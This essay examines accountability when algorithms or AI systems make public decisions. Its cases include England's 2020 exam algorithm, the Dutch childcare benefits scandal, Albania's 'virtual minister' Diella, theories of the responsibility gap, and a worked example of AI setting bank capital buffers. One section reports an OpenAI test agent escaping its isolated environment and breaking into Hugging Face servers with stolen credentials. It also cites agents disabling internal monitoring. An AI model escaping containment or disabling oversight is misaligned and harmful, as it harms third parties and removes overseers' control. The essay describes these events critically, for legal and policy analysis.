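In March 2020 the British government closed England's schools because of the pandemic and cancelled the summer's exams. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in every subject. The predictions were generous overall, so Ofqual used a statistical model, simple compared with modern AI, to bring results closer to those of earlier years.

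For a large class, Ofqual took the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in that subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and gave them out in order of rank. If one pupil in 20 at a school usually failed chemistry, the lowest-ranked pupil in a similar class of 20 would fail, even if the teacher had predicted a C. For very small classes, Ofqual used the teachers' predictions, which helped private schools because they had more such classes.

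A-level results, which decide most university places, came out on Thursday 13 August. About 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' predictions. Pupils protested outside the education ministry in London and chanted against the algorithm, and members of the governing party complained too. Scotland had abandoned a similar method two days before the results came out. On Monday 17 August the government and Ofqual announced that pupils would receive their teachers' grade if it was higher.

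Protesters wanted the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, to resign, but he kept his post for another year. Ofqual's head, Sally Collier, resigned on 25 August. A day later the government removed Jonathan Slater, the education ministry's most senior civil servant, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. Williamson had told Ofqual in March to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years, so the officials who left had largely been carrying out a minister's instruction.

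Backlash gave thousands of pupils back their university places, but it also pushed up grades. The share of A-level entries in England with one of the top two grades rose from 25% in 2019 to 38% in 2020, and did not return to roughly its 2019 level until 2023. Some universities had more students than they had planned for. A slower reform might have corrected individual grades more precisely, but it would have come too late for pupils who needed an answer before term started.

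### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to account for it afterwards. For years the tax authority read the law so strictly that parents who could not account for a small part had to repay everything. A family that received €15,000 and could not prove it had paid €300 of its own share might have to repay it all. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to select which applications its staff should check.

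Families faced these demands one at a time. Officials often did not tell them what they had done wrong, so many parents assumed the mistake was theirs. A program that harms 30,000 families over ten years harms about eight a day across a whole country, and those families are unlikely to meet. English pupils, by contrast, all opened their results on the same morning and had a teacher's prediction to compare them with. Australia's Robodebt letters also reached people separately over a period of years.

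In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and the public did not learn of it until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families, but the wider practice continued.

A few persistent people eventually exposed the harm. The lawyer Eva González Pérez represented parents whose payments the authority had stopped. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws found documents, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers. When parents asked for their files in 2019, some received pages that officials had blacked out almost completely, which gave newspapers and television an image of official secrecy.

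For most of this time, the parents were attacked as suspected fraudsters, and anger turned to ministers late. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax authority, resigned in December 2019. A year later, a parliamentary inquiry found fault with ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, more than seven years after the risk model came into use.

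The resignation did little harm to the prime minister, Mark Rutte, whose party came first again in the election two months later and who remained in office. The backlash did lead the government to promise affected parents at least €30,000 each in compensation, although many waited years for a final settlement. The country's highest administrative court had already dropped the all-or-nothing reading of the law in October 2019. That change was as important as anything done to the software, because the model only chose whom to check, while the legal rule, which people had written and interpreted, turned a small error into a ruinous debt.

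### Anger at AI companies and data centres

An AI system that decides benefit claims would probably cause harm one household at a time, as in the Dutch case. Data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI models run on, are a more visible target for current anger at AI companies. Neighbours can see a data centre and hear its cooling fans. They may blame it for a higher electricity bill, and they elect people who can refuse it permission.

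In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against Project Blue, a large data centre project, after residents objected to the water and power it would use. The developer then pursued a site outside the city limits with a design that needed less water. In November 2025 voters in Georgia removed two members of the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were a prominent issue. Voters could not remove the people who run AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk, but they could remove the commissioners.

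These campaigns can correct the problems that residents complain about, such as noise, water use and who pays for new power lines, but they do much less about a model's decisions. Refusing a building permit, like blockading the Appellate Body, makes the whole activity harder without changing any particular rule. A family that an AI system wrongly refuses a benefit has a narrower complaint, and the data centre running the model may be in another state, too far away for the family to protest there. Even if residents there stopped the data centre, the welfare office could send its claims to a different one.

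## When no identifiable person made the decision

A family that wants to challenge a refused benefit may find that nobody can say who refused it. Someone may have made the decision but stayed hidden. Dozens of people may each have contributed a little, so that no single contribution explains the result. Or nobody may have chosen the result, because it came from a process that the people involved did not understand well enough to predict. Investigators can use records to identify a hidden decision-maker, but even perfect records won't lead them to a culprit if nobody chose the result.

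### What committees already do

Expert bodies often hide who decided. The ECB's accounts of its rate meetings leave out names, and the IMF's own evaluators could not always find out who had made decisions about Greece. In such cases somebody still knows who decided, even if only the members do.

Spreading a decision over many people is just as common. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson opposed blaming whoever is at the top, because that excuses their subordinates and the person at the top may not have known what the subordinates were doing. He also opposed blaming everyone collectively, because then nobody in particular has to change anything. He preferred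 to judge officials individually, by what each knew and did, and he did not accept "someone else would have done it anyway" as a general excuse.

A committee can adopt a policy that most of its members oppose. Suppose three central bankers agree to raise interest rates only if inflation is too high and the economy is strong enough to bear it. Anna thinks both are true. Boris thinks inflation is too high but the economy is too weak, and Clara thinks the economy is strong enough but inflation is not too high. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and rates go up, although Boris and Clara oppose the increase. That comes close to an outcome nobody chose, but each banker can still explain their vote, and together they can change the voting method.

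Hand-written software usually has an identifiable decision-maker too. Nobody looked at the individual files in Australia's Robodebt program, but people chose to average incomes. A system trained on examples is different because nobody wrote the rule it applies. A licensing office might train one on ten years of its own decisions, and the system might start refusing people who filled in the form at night, because those forms happened to be correlated with unpaid fees in the old data. No official or engineer wanted that rule or knew about it. Accidents have always happened without anyone choosing them, but it is new for a particular person to receive a decision, with a letter and a stated reason, that no person made.

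Few of the cases that reach the news under the heading of "AI deciding" fit this description, and the best-known one does not.

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began as a chatbot in January 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The National Agency for the Information Society, which runs the Albanian government's online services, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. He promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible", the German broadcaster DW reports.

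Diella was not in the 16-member cabinet that the president approved on 15 September. A presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". According to the newspaper Koha, he then used part of his speaking time in parliament to let the avatar address the members, because it had no other right to speak under the decree. Opposition members had banged on their desks when he presented it on 18 September, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

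Diella's duties are still vague. Rama has said it will eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, but in August 2026 IntelliNews reported that the government had not yet fully explained how. Albania's Constitutional Court has since described it as a tool for processing data in procurement, which is an advisory role at most, despite its title.

Channels TV reported that the opposition leader Sali Berisha, himself accused of corruption, asked "Who will control Diella?" and called it unconstitutional. A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) described the virtual minister as another extension of Rama's personal control over a state whose institutions his party had largely captured. Thirty-nine opposition deputies went to the Constitutional Court, arguing that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution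 or in law.

The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 because no ground for review applied, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026). The disputed wording affected only Rama and laid down no general rule, the deputies were not a party to any conflict between state bodies, and there was no actual official whose eligibility the judges could check. The court added that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, so the legal power to award a contract stays with officials.

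The full reasoning followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program without legal capacity and therefore without rights of its own. Two judges dissented and would have struck the wording down. The opposition lost the case, but under the court's reasoning Diella is only software that Rama answers for, not a minister.

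On 16 December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced an investigation into tenders at the agency that built Diella, and the agency's director and deputy director were placed under house arrest, according to Tirana Times. False stories about Diella had circulated some weeks earlier, but this investigation is real. Prosecutors accuse the two officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some of it in cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The suspect contracts do not include Diella's own development.

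By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials but had not indicted anyone. On 26 August police arrested the businessman whom prosecutors accuse of leading the group. Gazeta Jon's *Ergys Agasi, 'koordinatori' me ndikim në majat e pushtetit* (2026) reports that in September a court suspended the head of the state intelligence service and ordered house arrest, on suspicion of helping the businessman while he was on the run. The Supreme Court has replaced the former agency director's house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report to investigators twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026) shows that she was still reporting on 17 November. The charges and suspicions all remain allegations.

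If the allegations are true, people corrupted the tenders at stages that bid-scoring software wouldn't cover. Suppose three firms bid €8 million, €10 million and €11 million for the same work, and threats make the lowest bidder withdraw. Software that scores the remaining bids correctly would pick the €10 million one, and the public would overpay by €2 million. Software might still remove one opportunity for bribery, since nobody can bribe it. But officials would still write the tender conditions, run the servers and decide which bids count, and an on-screen minister draws attention away from them. Ordinary investigative work found the suspects in this case, as one would expect when people still make the decisions but are hidden from view.

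### The responsibility gap

Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody chose the outcome. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias noted that we normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and knew enough to foresee its behaviour. An engineer who programs a lift to skip the fourth floor meets both conditions. But if the lift learns from passenger traffic which floors to serve, its rules change after it leaves the factory, and the engineer and the building's owner may be unable to predict them. Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold either responsible, and a lift cannot take the blame. He concluded that society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

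Matthias wrote mainly about machines that keep learning while in use. Developers usually fix a language model's parameters before they release it, so a government can test the same version that it will use. This narrows the responsibility gap, although nobody can test the model on every file that might arrive.

The size of the gap depends on what exactly a person must foresee to be responsible. An office that lets a system decide 100,000 claims a year with a known error rate of 1% cannot say which families it will wrong, but it knows there will be about 1,000. Whoever approves the system has knowingly accepted those errors and can reasonably be required to justify them and pay for an appeals process. Matthias's argument is strong only for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect, like the night-time forms, and it weakens with each incident because the next office has been warned.

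### Punishment and scapegoats

A public fund can compensate a family for harm even if everybody took reasonable care, but punishment normally requires a guilty person. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher predicted that robots would cause more harm and that people would still want to see a culprit punished. A robot cannot deserve punishment, and its makers and owners often will not either. Danaher feared that people would then look for scapegoats or lose respect for the law. He also thought this gap might help those who believe that criminal justice relies too much on retribution.

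The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the likeliest scapegoat in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The person closest to an automated system can absorb blame that would otherwise reach its designers and owners, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but much of the blame still fell on the operators.

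A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, followed a similar pattern in court. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept changing how it classified her, and Uber had disabled the car maker's own emergency braking. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver did something wrong, but Uber had designed a job in which a person watches a machine for hours and then has seconds to react, which is rather similar to the job of an official who has two minutes for each of 200 files.

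So when no identifiable person made a decision, there can be too little blame or too much. Too much may be more common in practice, because the person whose name is on the file is so easy to find.

### Making someone answerable in advance

The standard reply to Matthias is that a responsibility gap opens only if nobody has been made responsible beforehand. The law often assigns responsibility in advance, for example by making employers pay for harm their employees do at work, even if they chose and trained those employees with care. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens suggested that before an army uses an autonomous weapon, someone of high rank should agree to take the blame for whatever it does.

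It is fair to object that agreeing to take the blame does not make anyone guilty. A general who volunteers to be punished for something nobody could have foreseen may only be a willing scapegoat. The proposal is more convincing if the general answers for the decision to use the weapon, including how the army tested it, which risks it accepted and who could have stopped it, because people control those things.

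Liability law also covers only some kinds of harm. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and do not require victims to prove negligence. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data. A family that loses only money because a system wrongly refused its claim would have to seek compensation another way.

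Albania's decree named Rama as the person answerable for the virtual minister, Diella, before the software had any clear task. But accountability as Bovens defines it also requires disclosure, questioning and possible consequences. Parliament can question Rama about Diella, but his party holds most of the seats.

A named owner, the official who answers for a particular system, needs the power to switch it off, a budget for testing and access to its logs. If the owner lacks these, the government has only chosen in advance who will take the blame for failures that person had little power to prevent. Having such an owner matters most for purchased systems, because people tend to judge a public body less harshly when an outside supplier built the software.

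### California against OpenAI

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the agent as acting on its own, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. In August a group of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company.

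Bonta's accusation is about choices made before the break-in, so he does not need to find a person who ordered it. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. In his view, this makes the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers the community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. The state also seeks civil penalties and accuses the company of unfair competition, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

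Californian cities and counties have used nuisance law in a comparable way. They won a long case against three companies over lead paint. Other people had painted the houses, but the companies were liable because they, or firms they had taken over, had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

Much of the argument will probably be about what OpenAI could have foreseen, as it is in the dispute over Matthias's gap. Bonta called the attack a "predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, and counted it among 80 known incidents of lost control, though Bot Mutiny notes that the Guardian's report does not identify them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it does not help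 the company argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Some of Bonta's evidence is weaker on foreseeability. The suit cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, which may show a continuing risk but is little evidence of what anyone knew in July.

The suit is pending, so it is not yet proof that the law can close the gap, but it shows that a state can sue a company without claiming that anyone chose the harmful act. Even a complete victory would bring orders and money, but no prison sentences. When Florida sued in June over other alleged harms from ChatGPT, it named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. A ministry whose own agents broke into a company might be harder to sue than OpenAI, because many governments limit lawsuits against themselves.

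### Could the system itself be responsible?

Another proposal is to make the AI system itself the defendant. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", so that the robots themselves could owe compensation. The law already treats companies as persons, though they have no bodies either. If every system had its own compensation fund, victims might get paid without years of argument over fault.

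But a company has shareholders who lose money when it loses a case, and directors who can lose their jobs. A supplier could register an AI system as a legal person with €100,000 in assets, and the victims of a failure that caused €10 million in damage would have nobody else to sue.

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He added that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. A few weeks earlier, Albania's Constitutional Court had reached a compatible conclusion about Diella on the basis of legal capacity. The pope's warning is strongest against personhood that lets an AI system owe debts, because that would relieve humans of responsibility.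 Rights alone need not have that effect, since a small child has rights and courts still look to adults when something goes badly wrong in the child's care.

### What a human official supplies

Money and court orders replace only part of what a government loses when it removes an official from a decision. An official can also answer questions, resign, change their mind, refuse an order and worry about disgrace. A named owner can restore some of this.

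| What a human official does | Can a named owner restore it? |
|---|---|
| Answers for a decision | Yes for the system as a whole, only partly for a single case |
| Resigns | Partly, because the system stays in place |
| Changes their mind after a good argument | Mostly, if the owner can change the system |
| Refuses an order | Hardly at all |
| Fears disgrace | When approving the system, not in each case |

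An official who turned down a taxi licence can explain why, and the applicant's lawyer can challenge weak points in the explanation. The owner of a system can explain why the office bought it and what error rate the office accepted. The owner can also rerun an applicant's case with different inputs and report that the refusal depended on, say, a gap in employment. But because the owner did not make the decision, they can offer only a personal opinion on whether that gap was a good reason to refuse.

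An official who resigns gives something up and makes room for a person with other ideas. A resignation can also inform the public. In September 2011 Jürgen Stark announced that he would leave the ECB's board, although his term ran until 2014. Many observers took this as a protest against the bank's bond purchases and a sign of how deep the disagreement was. The owner of an AI system can resign too, but the system will keep deciding in the same way until someone changes it. The system itself will not resign in protest over a policy, so the public loses that kind of warning.

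Courts can also remove officials against their will. In 2025 an Albanian court suspended the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, because of pending criminal charges, and the authorities took her passport. ACQJ's *The Balluku Case* reports that no Albanian court had suspended a serving cabinet member before. Rama called the suspension unconstitutional interference. Prosecutors have since widened the investigation, and the case had no final ruling by June 2026, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Expands Investigation Into Former Deputy Prime Minister Belinda Balluku* (2026). In Diella's case, a court could apply these measures only to Rama or to the people who run the software.

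Experts do sometimes change their minds. In January 2013 the IMF's chief economist, Olivier Blanchard, and his colleague Daniel Leigh published evidence that forecasters had underestimated how much budget cuts would shrink European economies. The correction came late for Greece, but it came from the IMF's own staff. A good argument can also change a language model's output, but normally only in that one case, and the same paragraph may work for every applicant who copies it. An owner who listens to objections and has the system changed can avoid both problems. In this respect the system might even be better than a human office, where one persuaded official still has to convince the others.

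Refusal is the hardest to replace because it depends on how many people are needed to carry out an order. Suppose an unlawful order takes 200 officials to carry out, and each has a 2% chance of refusing publicly or telling a newspaper. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If software does the same work for a single owner who is as likely to refuse as each official, the chance is 2%. Real officials influence one another, and everyone in a frightened department may comply, so 98% is too optimistic. But the owner would still have to be much more willing to refuse than a typical official to provide the same protection.

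Developers can train a model to refuse unlawful requests, and every copy might then refuse, which no civil service could match. But the refusal will not last long if the government giving the unlawful order can also retrain the model or replace it with a more obedient one.

Fear of disgrace makes an official check a file twice before signing it. An AI system's owner may feel the same fear when approving the system, but is unlikely to feel it for each of the 100,000 decisions the system makes in a year. The owner may also feel less fear about errors that are unlikely to be discovered. Losing some of that fear has a benefit, because it also gives officials a reason to hide their mistakes. An AI system's logs could be a more reliable record than a department's files, as long as someone other than the owner keeps them.

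## Letting an AI system set a bank capital requirement

A named owner can make up for a missing official more fully in some decisions than in others. For example, a hypothetical European country must decide how much extra capital its banks should hold during a credit boom. It moves this decision from a committee of officials to an AI system in four steps.

### The countercyclical buffer

Banks tend to lend too freely in good times and cut back when they take losses, which makes recessions worse. The Basel Committee's countercyclical buffer requires them to hold extra capital when credit grows unusually fast. When the banking system comes under stress, the authorities release the buffer so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) treats any slowing of a credit boom as a side benefit.

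The Committee also supplies a formula, known as the guide. An authority adds up all lending to households and non-financial companies, divides it by GDP and subtracts the long-term trend of that ratio. The result is the credit gap, g, in percentage points. For a gap between 2 and 10, the guide is

buffer = 2.5% × (g − 2)/8

The benchmark for the countercyclical capital buffer depends on the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how far the ratio of credit to GDP is above its long-term trend. The benchmark is zero for gaps below 2 percentage points, rises linearly to 2.5% at 10 points, and stays at 2.5% for larger gaps. The percentage applies to risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily. A gap of 6 points gives 1.25%, or €1.25 billion of capital for a bank with €100 billion of such assets.

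The European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires a national authority to calculate the guide every quarter but lets the authority use its judgement in setting the rate. The authority must publish the gap, the guide, the rate it chose and its reasons. Banks normally get up to 12 months to meet an increase, but a cut takes effect immediately.

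### Why authorities depart from the guide

A recession can push the guide in the wrong direction. Suppose credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 148%, so the gap is 2 percentage points and the guide is zero. GDP then falls by 4% while credit and the trend stay the same. The ratio rises to 156.25%, the gap to 8.25 points and the guide to 1.95%. An authority that applied the formula mechanically would tell banks to hold almost €2 billion more capital per €100 billion of assets just when they should be using up their buffers.

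The trend is also purely statistical and misses turning points. After a long boom, it can stay so high that the gap remains negative for years, even if lending has picked up again. Because total credit falls slowly, the gap is a poor signal of when to release the buffer.

At the end of 2025 the Czech gap was −4.8 points, which gave a guide of zero. The Czech National Bank nevertheless raised its rate from 1.25% to 1.5% in June 2026. Its *Provision of a general nature I/2026* (2026) cites fast growth in new loans and a 10.4% rise in house prices over a year. The bank estimated that banks might need 55.8 billion koruna to cover unexpected losses and riskier loans, which corresponds to a rate of 1.78%. It repeated that it does not consider the gap reliable. Two named officials signed the decision.

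Such departures are normal. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, studied European rates from 2014 to 2023 and found that the guide did not explain them. The rates depended more on whether an authority had chosen to keep a positive buffer even in normal times. The United Kingdom does this, with a "neutral setting of 2%", according to A&O Shearman's *BoE's Financial Policy Committee publishes July 2026 Financial Stability Report* (2026). The rates also depended on how a country funds its bank supervision, which is harder to defend because that has no obvious connection with how risky lending is.

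Döme and Sigmund also provide the best argument for a mechanical rule. If European authorities had strictly applied the guide before the crisis of 2007–2008, banks would have built up about €289 billion of extra capital, more than the roughly €240 billion governments later spent supporting them. But the Basel Committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 after that crisis, with past crises in mind, so the guide would be expected to do well on this test. The totals also don't show which banks would have held the capital, which matters because extra capital at a Spanish bank could not have covered losses at a German one.

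*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a 2026 proposal for similar buffers on AI developers, describes a reference point like the guide as a way to force a public, reasoned decision rather than automate it. An AI system might combine the consistency of a formula with the wider evidence that the Czech officials used. The question is how much of the decision it should make.

### Four steps

In the hypothetical country, the banks have €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the gap is 6, and an independent six-member committee sets the buffer.

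| What the AI system does | Who can explain the rate | Who can change the system | Who is likely to take the blame | Who can reverse the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the guide | The committee | The committee | The committee | The committee |
| Recommends a rate | The committee, if it formed its own view | The committee and the supplier | The committee | The committee |
| Sets the rate unless overruled | The committee, if it examined the case | The committee and the supplier | The committee, which may point to the system | The committee |
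| Sets the rate without override | The system's owner, and only in part | The legislature, and the supplier through updates | The legislature and the owner | The legislature, by changing the law |

A spreadsheet could compute the guide. The main danger is bad data. If the system counted loans worth 3% of GDP twice in the latest quarter, the gap would rise from 6 to 9 percentage points and the guide from 1.25% to 2.19%. An official with the original figures could find the mistake in an afternoon.

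**Recommending a rate.** The system now uses data on individual loans, house prices and banks' borrowing costs to recommend a rate of 2%. This would require €750 million more capital than the guide does, and the committee has to decide whether the evidence justifies it. In Denmark, an expert council already recommends a rate each quarter and a minister sets it, according to the Systemic Risk Council's *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer*.

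A Danish minister can ask the council's members what persuaded them. The committee can partly find out what led to an AI system's result by rerunning the system with, for example, flat house prices.

An AI system that advises a committee can end up making the committee's decisions without anyone having chosen that. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect AI to spread "by stealth" into higher-level work at financial authorities, because it is cheap and good at particular tasks. Suppose the committee departs from the system's recommendation in nine of the first 12 quarters and in none of the next 12. The system may have improved, or the members may have stopped thinking for themselves. If each member writes down a rate before seeing the recommendation, those notes will help the authority tell which happened.

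**Setting the rate unless overruled.** The system's rate now takes effect after ten working days unless a majority of the committee replaces it. If members split three to three, the system's new rate takes effect, whereas the old rate would stay if the system had only made a recommendation. The committee must still publish reasons, but members who have not studied the case can only repeat the system's reasons.

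A wrong cut is also harder to undo than a wrong increase. If the system wrongly raises the rate, the committee can cancel the increase before banks have to meet it. If it wrongly cuts the rate from 2% to zero, it frees €2 billion that banks may pay out to shareholders, although supervisors can block imprudent payouts. The committee can restore the 2%, but banks would normally have up to a year to rebuild the capital. A safer rule would therefore let increases take effect by default but require a vote for cuts. The vote need not delay an urgent cut for long, because a committee can meet within a day in a crisis.

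To let the AI system set the rate without override, the country would probably need a change in EU law first, because the directive gives the decision to an authority that exercises judgement. Only new legislation could then correct a bad rate. The owner could report which inputs mattered, but nobody would have judged for themselves that 2% was right.

The buffer is a poor candidate for this step because the decisions that matter most are rare. The system would make 40 quarterly decisions in ten years, possibly none of them in a crisis. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* contrasts such decisions with routine bank regulation, where AI has ample data, clear objectives and many repeated decisions to learn from. Financial crises are also mostly unlike one another. In March 2020 European authorities cut or released their buffers because of the pandemic. A system trained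 on earlier credit booms might have classified companies' heavy borrowing to survive as another boom and raised the rate.

Banks would also study the system. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) warn that AI helps private firms optimise against existing rules. If a bank could predict how the system reacts to each type of loan, it could move risky lending into the types the system weighs least. Banks can try this with a committee too, but members who notice can change their approach at the next meeting.

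The same concern is a reason for authorities to use AI themselves. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research group at the London School of Economics, argues that supervision may become ineffective if private firms keep getting further ahead of the authorities in their use of AI. This is a strong argument for giving the committee good AI analysis, but a much weaker one for taking away its vote.

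### Many countries, one model

A bank that lends abroad must hold a weighted average of the buffers in the countries where it lends. Suppose a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets lends equally in ten countries, and the right rate in each is 2%. If one country's system wrongly sets zero, the bank's requirement falls to 1.8%, which leaves it €200 million short. If all ten countries use the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere, the bank is €2 billion short.

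Sharing a model can make countries' errors coincide without making them more frequent. If ten countries each have a system that is wrong in 10% of quarters, an average of one country is wrong per quarter, whether or not the errors are shared. But all ten would be wrong together in one quarter out of ten billion if their errors were independent, and in one quarter out of ten if their errors were fully shared. Setting the requirement too high would also be harmful, because banks in all ten countries might cut lending at the same time.

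As a partial safeguard, the Basel rules let the authority in a bank's home country demand more capital than the foreign country's rate implies, though it should not accept less. This helps only if the home authority can see that the foreign rate is too low, which is unlikely if it relies on the same model.

Countries already share the guide, and this does little harm because they depart from it so often. Shared recommendations are riskier. A committee might be reassured that systems in nine other countries agree with its own, although the ten recommendations amount to one opinion. Once the rate takes effect by default, a committee that overrules the system has to explain why its rate differs from those of nine neighbours that let the default stand. If committees cannot override the system, ten legislatures would have to act to remove a shared error.

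*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) studies the related problem of financial firms' AI models reacting alike. It proposes stress tests that expose the models to a common shock and measure how similar they are. Authorities could test their own systems this way with invented crises. Buying from different suppliers would not be enough to prevent similar reactions if every supplier had trained its model on the same few historical crises.

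According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a shared model also becomes a more attractive target for attackers as the number of institutions that depend on it grows, which is a reason to cap that number as well as assess the risk.

### Tucker's principles

Paul Tucker's *Unelected Power* (2018) sets out when a democracy may give power to an agency that politicians cannot steer from day to day. Tucker is a former deputy governor of the Bank of England and thinks that technocracy should retreat a little. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the principles, which begin with seven conditions:

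1. The legislature can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
3. Governments have trouble committing themselves to the policy.
4. The policy tools should work, and experts outside the agency can judge them.
5. The agency makes no big choices about distribution or society's values.
6. The legislature is able to oversee the agency.
7. Society can give officials the kind of esteem that ties them to the goal.

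An AI system that computes the guide or recommends a rate does not need to meet these conditions, because the committee keeps the power to set the rate. Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that expertise alone cannot justify an independent agency, since experts could publish their advice and let politicians decide. By the same reasoning, if a system forecasts crises better than the committee, the committee should consider its forecasts, but their accuracy alone does not justify letting the system set the rate.

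The stronger reason to go further is that politicians may not keep a commitment to a strict buffer. Voters like easy credit, and Tucker notes that "it might suit politicians to allow exuberance in asset markets". Society's preferences are also fairly stable, because people consistently want to avoid financial crises. The buffer therefore meets the second and third conditions whether it is set by people or software.

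The goal is harder to specify. Tucker says that nobody has proposed a monitorable objective for managing the credit cycle, and would instead have politicians approve a standard of resilience for the financial system. A law that told the AI system to "keep credit at a healthy level" would not set a monitorable objective. The legislature could instead require that banks be able to keep lending through a 6% fall in GDP combined with a 30% fall in house prices. Outside researchers could check this with their own stress tests if they had the data and did not have to use the system's model.

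Every buffer affects distribution, since more expensive credit hurts first-time buyers more than existing homeowners. *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* objects that enforcing a ban on distributional choices would mean ending central bank independence, which it considers as undesirable as leaving those effects unchecked. Tucker bars only "big choices", and for the buffer the line is fairly easy to draw. The system could set one rate for all lending but have no power to treat groups of borrowers differently. The committee should keep for itself any decision on a buffer for a single sector, such as home loans, which the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) describes as optional.

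Whether the last two conditions are met depends on whether the committee can overrule the system. If it can, the legislature can ask its members why they did or didn't, and their reputations still depend on the result. Without an override, the legislature can question only the owner, and nobody is left to be motivated by the esteem that Tucker relies on. Esteem is arguably just a way to keep people to a goal, so software with fixed instructions wouldn't need it if we could be sure that training had given the system the intended goal.

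Tucker also wants a committee with one vote per member, partly because open disagreement informs the public. Six copies of one model would add nothing to public understanding, though a published disagreement between two quite different models might. In an emergency that legislators never imagined, he wants the agency to consult elected politicians before it uses its powers in a new way, so somebody has to recognize that the emergency is of that kind. A system without an override fails this test too. Tucker's principles could therefore support, at most, letting an AI system make a default decision that people can override, on strict terms.

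### An owner, an expiry date and a working staff

Besides the monitorable goal and the limit on distributional choices, the law should name a person responsible for the system, most obviously the committee's chair. The chair would sign the published reasons each quarter, have access to every log and be able to suspend the system the same day. If the chair suspended it, the committee would set the rate as before.

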